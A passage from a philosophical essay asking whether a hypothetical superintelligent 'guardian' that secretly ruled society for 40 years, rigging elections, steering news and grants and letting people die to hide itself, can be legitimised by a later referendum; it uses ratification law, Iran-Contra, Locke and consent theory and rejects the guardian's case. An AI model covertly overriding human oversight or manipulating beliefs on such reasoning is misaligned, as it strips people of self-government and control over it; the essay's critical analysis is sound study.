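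The principal must know the material facts. If directors keep the van without knowing that the clerk also promised the dealer a ten-year service contract, they can escape the deal unless they realised they were missing something. The guardian's records are complete, but most voters would have read only summaries. Suppose it emerges in year 43 that the guardian let 3,000 people drown in a flood because a warning would have exposed it. People who voted yes without knowing this could fairly say that they had not ratified it. Their complaint would be weaker if they had voted knowing that they lacked facts of this kind. A careful guardian would therefore leave several years between the disclosure and the vote.

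The principal also needs capacity, which roughly means being an adult of sound mind when ratifying. The voters have that, if we set aside for now what 40 years of steered news did to their judgment. But the principal must have existed when the act took place, and nobody under 40 existed in year 0. The guardian could reply that it acted for the people as a body, which outlives its members, just as a company can ratify a contract after some of its shareholders have changed. That is reasonable, but a body can give up only its own complaints. The directors can ratify the purchase of the van, but they can't forgive the clerk on behalf of a cyclist he hit while driving it back.

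Ratification also has no effect if circumstances have since changed so much that it would be unfair to bind the other party. If somebody agrees without authority to sell a house, and the house burns down, the owner can't then ratify the sale and demand the price from the buyer. The candidate whom the guardian defeated in year 8 is in a similar position to the buyer. At the time he could have challenged the result or run again. If he was 50 then, he is 82 at the referendum and can do neither in practice, so it would be unfair for the public to ratify the election and treat his complaint as settled.

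An earlier obstacle is that a principal can ratify only the acts of an agent, or of someone claiming to be one. An agent works on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A neighbour who repaints a house while the owners are on holiday may be doing it for their benefit, but he isn't their agent, so they can thank him and keep the colour without being able to ratify the repainting. The guardian is much more like the neighbour, because it acted for people's good and never accepted their control.

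Finally, a principal can't ratify only part of a transaction, so the firm can't keep the van and refuse to pay for it. But the guardian's rule consisted of many thousands of separate acts, and people might want to ratify the prevention of the war and reject the leaks and the steered grants. A single yes-or-no referendum doesn't let them do that, and many of the 80% may simply have been voting for peace.

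Governments have sometimes protected officials by ratifying their actions afterward. In 1840 a British naval officer, Joseph Denman, exceeded his orders by freeing enslaved people on the West African coast and burning the buildings where traders had held them. British ministers approved his actions when they heard of them. A Spanish slave trader named Buron sued Denman, and in 1848 an English court held that the ministers' approval had the same effect as an order given beforehand.

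Because of the ratification, Buron lost his claim against the man who caused the damage and could seek compensation only from the Crown. If the public ratified the guardian's rule in the same way, the scientist would have to seek compensation from her fellow citizens, who hadn't known about the guardian either.

### Why a president can't approve covert action afterwards

American law now forbids the president from approving a covert action retroactively. Before the action is carried out, the president must make a *finding*, a formal determination that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security.

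In November 1985, the CIA helped ship missiles to Iran without a presidential finding to authorize it. The shipment was part of the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. The CIA's general counsel then drafted a finding that retroactively approved what officials had done, and President Reagan signed it on December 5. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the signed copy and told Congress that the document would have been politically embarrassing.

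Congress changed the law in 1991 so that a presidential finding can no longer authorise or sanction any part of a covert action "which already has occurred". If there is no time to write a finding first, the president may decide without one, but somebody must record the decision in writing at the time, and the finding must follow within 48 hours.

Retroactive findings are banned because a finding is meant to make the president take responsibility while the outcome is still unknown, and normally to give a few members of Congress a chance to object before the operation starts. If a finding could come later, officials would be tempted to act first and hope for a signature. The president could wait for the outcome, sign only if the operation succeeded, and otherwise let subordinates take the blame.

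The referendum has the same defect, because the guardian asks for approval after it has prevented the war. Suppose ten guardians in ten worlds take the same gamble, and six of them cause a disaster. If only the four successful ones come forward, every referendum will be about a success. An 80% vote in favour would be weak evidence of whether a guardian should have taken the gamble.

### Breaking the law and owning up

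Some political thinkers accept that a ruler must occasionally act before getting approval. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke defended *prerogative*, a power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. In his example, somebody pulls down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke thought people would judge such acts by whether they served the public good, and would tolerate a great deal from a good prince.

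Locke agreed with the saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors would claim the same powers and cite the good princes as precedent. A guardian that prevented a war and won 80% of the vote would be a very good prince, and the next AI that wanted to rule secretly could cite it. If a ruler and the people disagreed about prerogative, Locke thought that no judge on earth could decide between them. The people could only "appeal to Heaven", which in practice meant resisting by force, a weak remedy against a superintelligence.

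Abraham Lincoln asked for approval much sooner. After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, he blockaded Southern ports, expanded the army and navy, and allowed commanders to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, all while Congress was out of session. On July 4 he told a special session of Congress that he had taken some of these measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress would ratify them.

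In August 1861 Congress approved Lincoln's military orders as if it had authorised them in advance. It left out his suspension of habeas corpus, and did not pass a law authorising suspension until 1863. Congress could therefore choose which measures to approve, and it could also have refused him money or impeached him. It had convened less than three months after his first orders, and the blockade was already public knowledge.

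*Chaos and Rules* (Oren Gross, 2003) proposes a general model of this kind of conduct, called *extra-legal measures*. An official who faces a catastrophe may break the law if she believes it necessary to protect the public, but she must then publicly admit what she did. The public decides afterwards whether to punish or forgive her. A prosecutor may decline to bring charges, a jury may acquit, or the legislature may pass a law protecting her from liability. Voters may also vote her party out of office. She must act without knowing which of these will happen, and Gross relies on that uncertainty to make officials think hard before breaking the law.

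A German case comes fairly close to the model. In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, ordered an officer to threaten a kidnapper with pain unless he revealed where he was holding an 11-year-old boy. Daschner recorded the order in the police file the same day. The kidnapper talked, but the boy was already dead. In 2004 a court convicted Daschner and the officer but gave them only suspended fines, which the European Court of Human Rights later criticised as far too light. By recording the order, Daschner had still exposed himself to the judgment of people who could have sent him to prison.

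Critics doubt that many officials would behave like this. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects that the model gives up on governing emergencies by law. He argues that officials who know they may be forgiven for breaking the law will come to expect forgiveness, and the exceptions will spread. He would prefer legislatures and judges to design controls that work in emergencies, such as tribunals that can examine secret evidence. The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet stresses that politics ultimately restrains emergency power, so the model depends on the public's vigilance, which may be weak just after a bad fright or a lucky escape.

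Gross replies that officials facing a real catastrophe will break the law whatever scholars recommend, so what matters in practice is what they do next. If they admit openly that they broke the law, the rule stays as it was. The usual alternative is to stretch the law to cover what they did, which lets every later official use the stretched version. He also thinks that having to confess, with no guarantee of mercy, makes breaking the law riskier for officials than Dyzenhaus acknowledges.

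This answer works fairly well for human officials, but only if they confess promptly and candidly and face a real risk of punishment. Prompt confession matters because it lets the public stop the next breach. The guardian confesses only after interfering in elections for 40 years. Its confession may be fully candid, but it can be punished only if it agrees. Dyzenhaus's worry that officials will come to expect forgiveness is also more serious here, since the guardian can time the vote to its own advantage.

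Gross's model would much better suit a guardian that intervened once, to stop a missile launch, and explained itself the next morning to people who could shut it down. It would have broken the law on one night, and everyone affected could still have their say.

### The dead and the irreversible

Some of the guardian's actions cannot be undone by any inquiry, payment or vote. Nobody can rerun the year 8 election with the electorate of that time. A legislature could repeal the laws the winner passed, but by then people will have married, emigrated and built houses under them, and repeal might harm more people than it helped. The public's decision whether to forgive the guardian also cannot bring back the people it let die to protect its secret.

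Others died of ordinary causes without learning they had a ruler. If people usually live to about 80, nearly everyone who was over 40 in year 0 has died by the referendum. These people had voted the longest in elections that the guardian did not interfere with, so they would have been especially useful witnesses. They can't question the guardian, vote on its rule or claim compensation.

Relatives can do only some of this for people who have died. In July 2012, lawyers applied for Susan Ngondi's nephew to take over her claim, but did not pursue the application at the hearing. Even if he had taken over the claim, he could not have supplied her missing testimony. The defeated candidate's daughter could accept a payment or an apology in year 40. But if her father died in year 20 believing the voters had rejected him fairly, the disclosure came too late to correct his belief, and she can't know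 whether he would have forgiven the guardian.

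## Consent, gratitude and vindication after the event

A public can forgive the guardian, or decline to punish it, without thinking that it acted rightly. But the guardian wants people's approval in year 40 to make what it did in years 1 to 40 permissible. Suppose for now that the voters have read every file and thought hard about them, and that 40 years of steered news have not distorted their judgment. It is still unclear how their approval could change the moral standing of an election that the guardian tipped in year 8.

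### A wager on what people will think later

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in connection with paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In a 1972 article, Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will later recognise that the restrictions were wise. He called this "future-oriented consent" and saw it as a limit on parental power. A father who makes his daughter practise the piano is betting that she will be pleased about it at 20. If he can't honestly expect that, he has less excuse for making her practise.

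Rosemary Carter developed the idea into a fuller account of justified paternalism in 1977. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, lists her conditions. The subject may consent explicitly before the interference. Failing that, she may consent explicitly afterwards, or be disposed to consent once somebody asks her or gives her relevant information. *Subsequent consent* is consent that comes after an intervention and supposedly makes it permissible.

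The guardian would prefer Carter's account to Dworkin's, because Dworkin wrote about children and the guardian ruled adults. Carter's last condition also doesn't require a vote, only that people would agree once they learned about the war.

### Three objections

Van De Veer objected that consent cannot apply retroactively. On Carter's account, a person who consents gives up a right that she held until then. Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how somebody could give up on Friday a right that another person had violated on Monday. Tziporah Kasachkoff similarly argued that an owner who later approves of a theft doesn't turn it into borrowing. Gunderson (2008) repeats her point in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*.

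Gunderson also explains why it matters that consent comes before the act. A right to refuse protects people because it makes the act wrong at the time and lets them control what others may do to them. A patient's right to refuse surgery would give her little protection if the surgeon could operate first and wait to see whether she approved afterwards.

The subject may also die before she can consent. Van De Veer later imagined her being struck by lightning or, more probably, a car. If the interference needed her later consent, its morality would then depend on chance. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, uses a similar case to argue that later opinions don't matter at all. Four-year-old Billy eats only his ice cream, so his father withholds it until he has finished his vegetables. Husak holds that the father was justified even if a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to have a view on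 this.

Husak thinks the father was justified because the restriction was reasonable. It interfered only slightly, had an obviously valuable aim and was likely to work, Billy was badly placed to decide for himself, and a parent has a special responsibility for his child. The guardian also had a valuable aim, and its methods worked. But arranging a society's elections for 40 years is not a slight interference, and most of the guardian's subjects were competent adults who had never heard of it. Husak is unsure how much the special relationship matters and thinks it is irrelevant in a real emergency. That might excuse what the guardian did in the month before the war, but hardly what it did in the quiet years.

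Kasachkoff also objects that people change their minds, perhaps several times. Suppose 80% approve of the guardian's rule in year 40 but only 45% do in year 50. If later majority approval made the rule permissible, the guardian's acts in year 8 would apparently become permissible in year 40 and wrong again in year 50.

### Chwang's defence

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that each of these objections applies equally to prior consent. Since everybody accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, he concludes that subsequent consent can too.

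Chwang first separates consent from gladness. In his view, consenting to something means not minding it, in the practical sense of giving up any right to press charges or demand compensation. People can consent without being glad. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no desire for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind, and said so.

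People can also be glad that something happened without having consented to it. Suppose a prankster throws a man's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a venomous scorpion has just crawled into it. The man can later be glad to be rid of the scorpion and still demand payment for his wet belongings.

If consenting to something means not minding it, it is much easier to see how people can consent late. People can drop a complaint about something that has already happened, but that doesn't mean they never had one. When a creditor forgives a debt on Friday, the debtor no longer has to pay, but he did owe the money on Thursday. Chwang considers calling the attitude of not minding "forgiveness", though he says he isn't strongly attached to the name. People usually forgive acts that they think were wrong, so the name fits the critics' view at least as well as his.

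Chwang's distinction also makes the referendum harder to interpret. A mother whose son would have fought in the war may be very glad of the guardian's rule and still want compensation for a career it ruined. An old man may wish the rule had never happened but have no interest in pursuing a claim. If the ballot asks whether they approve, she will probably vote yes and he will vote no, but only he consents in Chwang's sense. The guardian would learn more about consent by asking people whether they give up their claims against it.

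Chwang answers the objection about death by distinguishing two standards. An act's permissibility might depend on what actually happens or on what the person acting could reasonably expect. A surgeon might operate on a patient who refused, because somebody tampered with the evidence to make it look as if she had agreed. By the first standard, the surgeon lacked consent, as does someone whose subject dies before giving it. By the second, both acted permissibly. The objection therefore counts against both prior and subsequent consent or against neither, provided that critics judge both by the same standard.

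This works for someone killed by lightning but not for someone who dies of old age. A woman who was 70 in year 0 would have to live to 110 to vote in the referendum. The guardian never received her consent and could not reasonably have expected to. Carter's last condition might still cover her if she would have agreed as soon as somebody explained the danger of war, but in that case the guardian could have explained it to her.

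Chwang points out that people also change their minds before an intervention, and that their latest opinion doesn't always count most. For example, a refusal someone gave while sober may outweigh consent they give the next day while drunk. He mentions Joel Feinberg's suggestion that the most voluntary decision should prevail, with earlier decisions perhaps winning ties. This would help the guardian only if people decided more voluntarily in year 40 than they would have in year 0. By year 40 they will know far more about the war, but the guardian will also have spent decades shaping their news, which may make their decision less voluntary.

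### When the guardian could have asked first

Chwang's comparison is most convincing when there was no chance to ask for consent beforehand. He uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. An official who has no time to warn him may seize him and turn him back, and Chwang thinks the man's later consent explains rather well why this is permissible.

The example depends heavily on the lack of time. If the official has ten minutes to talk to the man, he should warn him about the bridge and let him decide. The man may already know it is unsafe and have a good reason to cross anyway. The guardian had years to explain the danger of war, and since it could get any story to any editor, it would have had little trouble reaching people.

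Asking first matters because it lets people stop the act. If a man is kept from crossing a bridge and asked for his consent only afterwards, he can object, but he has already missed his appointment. Had the guardian asked in year 0, it would have risked refusal. By waiting until year 40, it shifted that risk onto its subjects, who will have lived under its rule for 40 years even if they refuse.

Chwang also accepts that if acts are judged by reasonable expectations, then strictly speaking the justified expectation of consent makes an act permissible, not the consent itself. This would permit a superintelligence too much, since a ruler that could forecast people's answers would never need to ask them. If it governed 5 billion adults and predicted their eventual consent with 99% accuracy, it would be wrong about 50 million of them, and the rest would also have lost the chance to decide for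 themselves.

Chwang could reply that a surgeon also relies on an expectation, because she may be wrong about whether her patient agreed. But the surgeon's belief is normally based on something the patient did, such as signing a form, while the guardian's is based on a forecast of what people will do decades later. The two kinds of consent are therefore less alike when the person intervening had time to ask and chose not to.

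The guardian's choice not to ask is evidence that people would have refused, since it presumably stayed hidden partly because it expected them to. Chwang says a conscientious agent should consider whether people mind beforehand as well as whether they will mind later. He also grants that in sexual matters a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given at another time, and says that such matters need special rules. Voting may need special rules too, since a citizen who signs away next year's vote can still cast it as she likes on the day.

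The student who cited Chwang's draft could also have asked first, and hardly anyone would say he did something terrible. But very little was at stake, and he could presumably have removed the citation if Chwang had objected. Subsequent consent seems most plausible for acts like this, which are small and easy to reverse. Some of the guardian's acts were small in themselves, but few were easy to reverse by year 40.

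### Being glad of a wrong act

If the guardian can't show that people consented to its rule, it might argue that the rule was justified because they were glad of it afterwards. The best-known discussion of this idea is Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck" (1976). Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children and goes to Tahiti to develop his art. The painter can't know beforehand whether he will become great. Williams argued that only success could justify his choice, so any justification would have to come afterwards.

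Some failures would count against the choice more than others. The painter would learn that he had been wrong to go if he reached Tahiti and painted badly, but he would never find out whether he had been right if an injury on the voyage ended his career. People would learn little about the guardian's judgment from an earthquake that destroyed its computers in year 5, but they would learn a great deal from a war that it caused by misjudging a general.

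Williams thought that success might justify the painter from his own point of view and still leave him unable to justify himself to the family he abandoned. The guardian is in much the same position with the scientist who lost her grant in year 8. The peace may be an excellent reason for the guardian not to regret its rule, but the scientist can fairly ask how losing her grant contributed to the peace.

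R. Jay Wallace's book *The View from Here* (2013) discusses the painter's case and argues that being unable to regret a decision doesn't mean it was justified. A successful painter may love his work so much that he can't wish he had stayed at home, but this attachment doesn't show that he was right to leave.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why later gladness about a choice is sometimes a good guide and sometimes a bad one. One evening she chose to work on a paper rather than go to a film because she would be glad of it the next day. Her reasoning was sound, since she would be glad because working was the better choice.

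Harman then considers a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. She can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. Her gladness will be reasonable and won't depend on any false belief. Even so, she should wait until she is older. Love for a particular child makes it reasonable for a mother to be glad the child exists, but before conception there is no child to love.

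Harman uses this case to argue that people who reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when they will be no worse placed to judge, need not always have that preference now, because attachments change what it is reasonable to prefer. Future gladness about an act is still some evidence that the act is right, but that evidence loses its force when the gladness comes from love for somebody, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

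By year 40 the guardian's subjects have many attachments of this kind. They have married people they met under its rule and built careers in fields it favoured. They can reasonably prefer the lives they have, and the guardian could have predicted in year 0 that they would. It could also have predicted that, without its rule, they would have felt much the same about the lives they led instead, except where the war had ruined those lives.

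Weighing how strongly people feel doesn't solve the problem, because the worse decision can produce the stronger feeling. In another of Harman's cases, a woman named Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet, and a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad of it, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was sensible. Strong gratitude in year 40 might likewise be weak evidence that the guardian chose well.

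In *Transforming Others* (2015), Howard extends the argument to people who decide for others. One example is an old clown from the Fratellini family who said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The son's blessing doesn't make this acceptable. Howard also distinguishes being happy about an outcome from endorsing the decision that led to it. If a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and wins four times the money, the child may enjoy the windfall and still think the father behaved terribly.

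Howard would still give later attitudes some weight, but only after comparing what people would feel under each available option. An act has better support if the people affected would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. If they would be glad either way, the decision needs another justification.

The guardian does well on this test if the only alternative was to do nothing, because survivors of the war would have regretted that nobody stopped it. But the guardian could also have openly offered help in year 1. If that would probably have worked, people would have been glad of it too, and might well have resented 40 years of secret rule in its place. Their gladness therefore supports preventing the war, but not doing so in secret.

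### Voters who exist because of the covert rule

Many voters would never have existed without the covert rule, which gives them a special reason not to wish it undone. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this sort of difficulty, which he called the *non-identity problem*, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If a couple had conceived a month later, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. The guardian changed who won elections, who got which jobs and what people stayed up late to watch. After a few years, these changes had probably affected the timing of nearly every conception.

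A voter aged 30 therefore can't easily complain that covert rule as a whole made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. If she is happy to be alive, she can hardly wish that the guardian had never started ruling.

If voters' ages are spread evenly between 18 and 80, about 35% of them were born after year 0. Suppose all of these younger voters voted yes because they were glad to exist. The other 45 points of the 80% yes vote would then have come from the older 65% of voters, which means about 69% of older voters voted yes. But this correction is too small, because many older voters have children who were born under the guardian's rule. A father who can't wish his daughter out of existence may feel unable to vote against the events that led to her birth.

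Voters can still condemn what the guardian did. A man whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad they met and also think the invasion that drove them there was a crime. The guardian can also wrong somebody without making her life worse overall, for instance by letting her believe that her vote decided an election when the guardian had already arranged the result.

The non-identity problem also applies only to what the guardian did before a person was conceived, because nothing it did later helped to bring that person into existence. The 30-year-old was conceived in about year 9, so she can consistently wish that the guardian had announced itself in year 10, and she can resent everything it did to her as a child and an adult.

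Her approval of the first nine years doesn't help the guardian much either. Gunderson argues that talk of future people consenting to present acts is confused. She had no vote in year 3 for the guardian to interfere with, so she has no complaint of her own about that year to give up. She can judge that year's election, as she can any election in history, but only the people who voted in it can forgive the guardian for interfering with their votes.

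Wallace thinks gladness leads people further than this, through a process he calls the *affirmation dynamic*. When people affirm something unconditionally, as parents affirm a child, they tend also to affirm whatever made it possible. According to *Can We Intend the Past*, his view is that love involves something like a willingness to bring about the conditions its object needed, even if nobody should have been willing to do so at the time. Wallace thinks the same happens in society, where people who value projects that past injustice made possible end up affirming the injustice, though they can see that it was wrong.

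Loving something probably doesn't always lead people to affirm the events that made it possible. The man in the earlier example seems able to love his family and hate the invasion without confusion. But if Wallace is right, the referendum is even weaker evidence than it looked, because people could affirm the guardian's rule simply because they love the lives they had under it. On Wallace's own account, their affirmation would not justify the rule.

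### Justification and vindication

Some people in year 40 will want to say that the guardian had no right to rule them but that they are glad it did. The political theorist David Owen's distinction between *justification* and *vindication* gives them a way to say this. An act is justified by reasons that are available independently and in advance. It is vindicated if people have no reason, all things considered, to regret it, even though it remains unjustified.

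Owen connects vindication with the problem of "dirty hands", in which a politician does something wrong to achieve a very good end. Michael Walzer's *Political Action* (1973), an essay on the problem, quotes Williams's remark that the best course on the whole may still involve "doing something wrong". On this view, a politician who achieves a good result has still done wrong, though people may be thankful that he was willing to do it.

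In a March 2026 essay for the Blog of the APA, Dorota Mokrosinska denies that necessity gives a state authority to act in secret. She applies Owen's distinction to argue that such secrecy remains unjustified but may be vindicated if the political community has no reason, all things considered, to regret it.

Even if its rule is vindicated, the guardian had no right to rule in years 1 to 40, and it can't cite the peace as authority to continue in year 41. Vindication also depends on whether people have reason to regret the rule, but the referendum shows only whether they do regret it. The 80% may be overlooking a good reason for regret, perhaps one that the 20% have found.

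If being glad to exist were enough to vindicate an act, the non-identity problem would mean that almost any large wrong would be vindicated in time, because eventually everyone alive would owe their existence to it. Mokrosinska's earlier paper, *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022), attributes vindication to the value an act brought about. This is a better standard, since the peace would be valuable whoever had been born to enjoy it. It also leaves people reason for regret if the guardian could have secured the same peace openly.

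A superintelligence might object that it can foresee in year 0 that people will have no reason for regret. It could then adopt a rule of acting whenever it foresees this, and so would have a justification in advance. Mokrosinska answers a similar objection with an argument by the legal scholars Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon that no rule can define exceptional cases, because a case that a rule covers is no longer exceptional, and officials would need another rule to tell them when to apply the first. This reply is not entirely convincing, since people apply rules with vague exceptions every day.

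Harel and Sharon make a stronger point, that necessity permits only single acts that respond to a particular danger and set no pattern for later decisions. Stopping a missile launch might fit that description, but 40 years of steering amounts to a policy.

Mokrosinska leaves open how a community should express vindication. One possibility she discusses is a pardon, which fits Owen's idea well because it normally implies an offence. A pardon can also be selective, so people could pardon the guardian for the secret acts that prevented the war but not for the scientist's grant.

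## Approval that the ruler's own influence has produced

The 80% who vote yes in year 40 formed their ideas about good government and machines partly from news that the guardian steered. Bernard Williams wrote his critical theory principle to address this kind of approval.

### Williams's principle, step by step

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, takes as an axiom that might does not make right. A state that claims authority over people, instead of just overpowering them, must justify its power to each of them in a way they can accept. Because rulers can drill people into accepting almost anything, he adds that acceptance "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that needs justifying.

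For its first 40 years, the guardian failed to meet Williams's demand simply because it offered nobody a justification. With no justification to accept, there was no acceptance to discount. The principle starts to matter in year 40, when the guardian explains itself and most people accept its justification.

The principle applies only when the power that needs the approval also produced it. Suppose a popular church had spent a century teaching people to welcome guidance from above. If the guardian had no part in this, the principle would not apply to the resulting approval, however bad the teaching was. It would apply if the guardian had been steering money to the church.

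The power must also be coercive. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, points out that Williams allowed a broad sense of coercion, which includes preventing people from hearing about other options. The guardian threatened nobody, but it was coercive in this sense on a large scale, because people could hardly choose between covert rule and self-government while they believed they already governed themselves.

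Williams thought the principle sound and said the difficulty was deciding what "produced by" means. Suppose 80% of voters approve of the guardian, and 55% would have approved after learning the same facts from a press it had never influenced. On a narrow reading, its influence produced only the other 25 points, and it still has a majority without them. On a broad reading, all 80 points are suspect, because the news it steered helped form every voter's opinion, even among those who would have approved anyway. The narrow reading seems fairer to the voters, but only the guardian could estimate the 55%, and it has an interest in the answer.

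If the approval doesn't count, the guardian's rule loses one possible justification, but this doesn't show that people oppose it. Another argument might still justify the rule, most obviously that the guardian prevented a war. Williams went further in a fuller discussion of the principle. He held that when a powerful group's own power is the basic reason weaker people accept a story justifying its advantages, the arrangement is to that extent unjust. The guardian would say that it gained nothing by ruling, but its critics could answer that power was the main advantage Williams had in mind.

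### Bad evidence or domination?

Aytac reads the principle as a rule about how people form beliefs. On this reading, the fault is circularity, as when someone trusts a source because of what that source has told her. For example, a voter may think the guardian is honest because its records show it behaving honestly, and trust the records because she thinks the guardian that kept them is honest. Her belief might be true, but she has no independent reason to hold it.

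Aytac then argues that this creates a problem for Williams, who wanted the principle to expose domination. A ruler might discriminate against one group, the outsiders, while everybody else, the insiders, comes to share an identity with her and out of loyalty accepts her claim to rule. Her use of power produced their acceptance, so the principle discounts it. But she used that power on the outsiders, and Aytac denies that she dominates the insiders, who have merely become biased. He compares them to a citizen who hears that the police have arrested a violent man and then gets careless about walking home at night. The arrest affected her judgment, but the police didn't coerce her.

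His remedy is a second condition. Acceptance fails to count if the power alone created it and the ruler exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question. He wants the revised principle to exclude approval that rests on information the ruler withheld, because the ruler then knows something its subjects don't. (Aytac's insiders and their ruler share the same bias, so neither has this advantage.)

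The revision does little to help the guardian's case, since the guardian exercised its power over the voters themselves and knew what it was hiding. The word "alone" helps more, because the peace is real and people would have some reason to be pleased about it whoever supplied their news. The case would be much weaker if the guardian had done nothing except make people think well of it.

Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, defends the same idea without needing to show that anybody is dominated. He argues that powerful people who shape the culture that supports them are judges in their own case, and that it would be reckless to expect an accurate verdict from them. His example is the belief that "father knows best", which is unreliable if it comes from growing up in a family that father runs. The belief may be true, but the children's agreement is poor evidence for it.

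Rossi would use this to filter measurements of public support, setting aside support that rests on badly flawed beliefs. The 80% is then a raw figure that still needs this filtering. The approach works fairly well if approval is treated as evidence, since a biased measurement can still be useful to someone who knows roughly how large the bias is. It works less well if approval is treated as authorisation, because a person either has the standing to permit something or doesn't.

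Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends Williams's wider theory against critics who think it relies on hidden moral claims or an unrealistic consensus. As Hall reads him, Williams never required everyone to accept a state's justification, and legitimacy comes in degrees. On this reading, the guardian would not have to win over the 20%. But Hall leaves the critical theory principle aside, and degrees of legitimacy don't help a ruler if none of the acceptance it has counts towards it.

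Hall also borrows the political theorist Mark Philp's description of Nazi Germany as a country run by a cabal, an "inner state" with no publicly recognised right to rule. The guardian had far better motives, but it was also an inner state for 40 years.

### Every parent does it too

The main objection to the principle is that other people have shaped everybody's judgment. A mother limits her daughter's sweets and also teaches her to care about her health. At 20 the daughter approves of the limits because of what her mother taught her. Chwang, who credits the point to Haley Richmond, observes that almost any successful upbringing works like this.

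Governments also influence whether their citizens approve of them. They write school curricula, fund broadcasters and put up statues, and citizens who admire their constitution often learned to do so in schools set up under it. If such influence invalidates approval, no government has valid approval, and it seems unfair to hold the guardian to a standard that nobody meets. The objection also applies to the guardian's critics, since the 20% who voted no had outside influences on their love of self-government too.

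The fact that a powerful person caused an opinion does not by itself make the opinion worthless. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew accepts that nearly all preferences form partly under outside influence. Williams accepted something similar about beliefs. Children learn geography because the law makes them go to school, and nobody thinks this discredits their belief that Paris is in France.

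Williams explained why lessons in geography differ from lessons in the justice of the regime. Teachers would have little reason to teach that Paris is in France unless it were true, and the lessons give pupils some idea of how to check, such as by looking at a map or going there. A ruling class has a reason to teach that its rule is just whether or not it is. Its pupils may have no other way of finding out, because the only people who claim to know about justice owe their position to the system.

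The guardian's subjects are closer to the second group of pupils. To check its account of the war, they would turn to historians, reporters and scientists, but the guardian has been steering research and the news for 40 years. Even if it did this honestly, voters can't be sure that any of these sources is independent of it.

Parents seldom have that much control for that long. By 20 the daughter has stayed with other families, read books her mother dislikes and perhaps had a boyfriend with different habits. Her mother's influence also competes with everybody else's. In a democracy, one party writes a history curriculum, the next rewrites it, and rival newspapers criticize both, but the guardian could place stories in those newspapers too.

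People can also make allowances for influence they know about. A boy who knows that his parents are committed vegetarians can treat their remarks about butchers with some caution. In year 20, nobody knew that the guardian was placing news stories, so nobody could treat those stories with extra caution for that reason.

Children have to get their values from somebody. A mother who refused to influence her daughter would be neglecting her, and the daughter would pick up her values elsewhere. But the adults of year 0 already had values, which the guardian could have left alone.

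None of these differences is absolute. Some parents raise their children in sects that keep out strangers and forbid outside books, and some governments own all the newspapers. But people already distrust the popularity of such parents and governments. The cases range from the mother with the sweets to the one-party state, and on most counts the guardian is closer to the one-party state, so the comparison with upbringing doesn't excuse the guardian.

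The guardian's best reply is that it hardly influenced people's views about government. Suppose it placed one news story in every 2,000, and nearly all of these concerned troop movements or a lying general. Ordinary schools would then have influenced the referendum far more than the guardian did. This reply could well be right, but it depends on what the guardian placed. Ten popular films in which a wise machine is proved right might change a voter's opinion of self-government more than a thousand reports on a border dispute would. People would have to check the records for material like those films.

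### Brainwashing and carefully chosen truths

Brainwashing is a natural place to look for a more exact line between approval that counts and approval that doesn't. Rosemary Carter and others who think subsequent consent can justify an act have to explain why brainwashed consent cannot. Otherwise their view would let a scientist do whatever he liked to people, as long as he also rewired them to agree afterwards.

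Chwang imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders. He first suggests treating the victims like other people who change their minds, and giving more weight to the opinion they held before the brainwashing. This works only for people who had an earlier opinion, unlike children whose parents indoctrinated them in a cult before they had the chance to object.

Most of the guardian's voters also reached adulthood after its rule began, so they had no earlier adult opinion about being ruled. If their ages are again spread evenly from 18 to 80, only about 35% were adults in year 0.

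Chwang's second answer is that brainwashing produces consent by skipping a person's reasoning, whereas the man the official drags back from the unsafe bridge still makes up his own mind afterwards. Chwang adds that brainwashing somebody to agree in advance would be just as bad, so the timing of the consent isn't the problem. He leaves it to future theorists of consent to say exactly which causes of consent are acceptable.

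Suppose now that the guardian never lied, and influenced people only by choosing which true stories to give editors. Say there are 100 facts that bear on whether people do well under the guidance of machines, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable. Over the years a voter hears 35 of these facts, and the guardian has arranged for 30 of them to be favourable. If she weighs them sensibly, she will think that about 86% of the evidence favours machine guidance, when the correct figure is 60%.

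Her reasoning was faultless, so her approval seems to count on Chwang's test. The test could be broadened to exclude it, on the grounds that the guardian bypassed her reason by controlling the information she reasoned from. But every editor who chooses a front page does the same on a small scale, so the broadened test could not distinguish brainwashing from ordinary influence without the earlier points about rivals and openness.

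Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, would give the guardian more support. Writing about medicine, he argues against the common view that people decide less autonomously when they are ignorant or mistaken. If he is right, the voter's ignorance of the 65 facts doesn't make her vote less autonomous. That is easier to believe when nobody arranged the ignorance, as when a patient happens not to read about a side effect, than when someone did, as when a surgeon hides the leaflet.

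### Sour grapes

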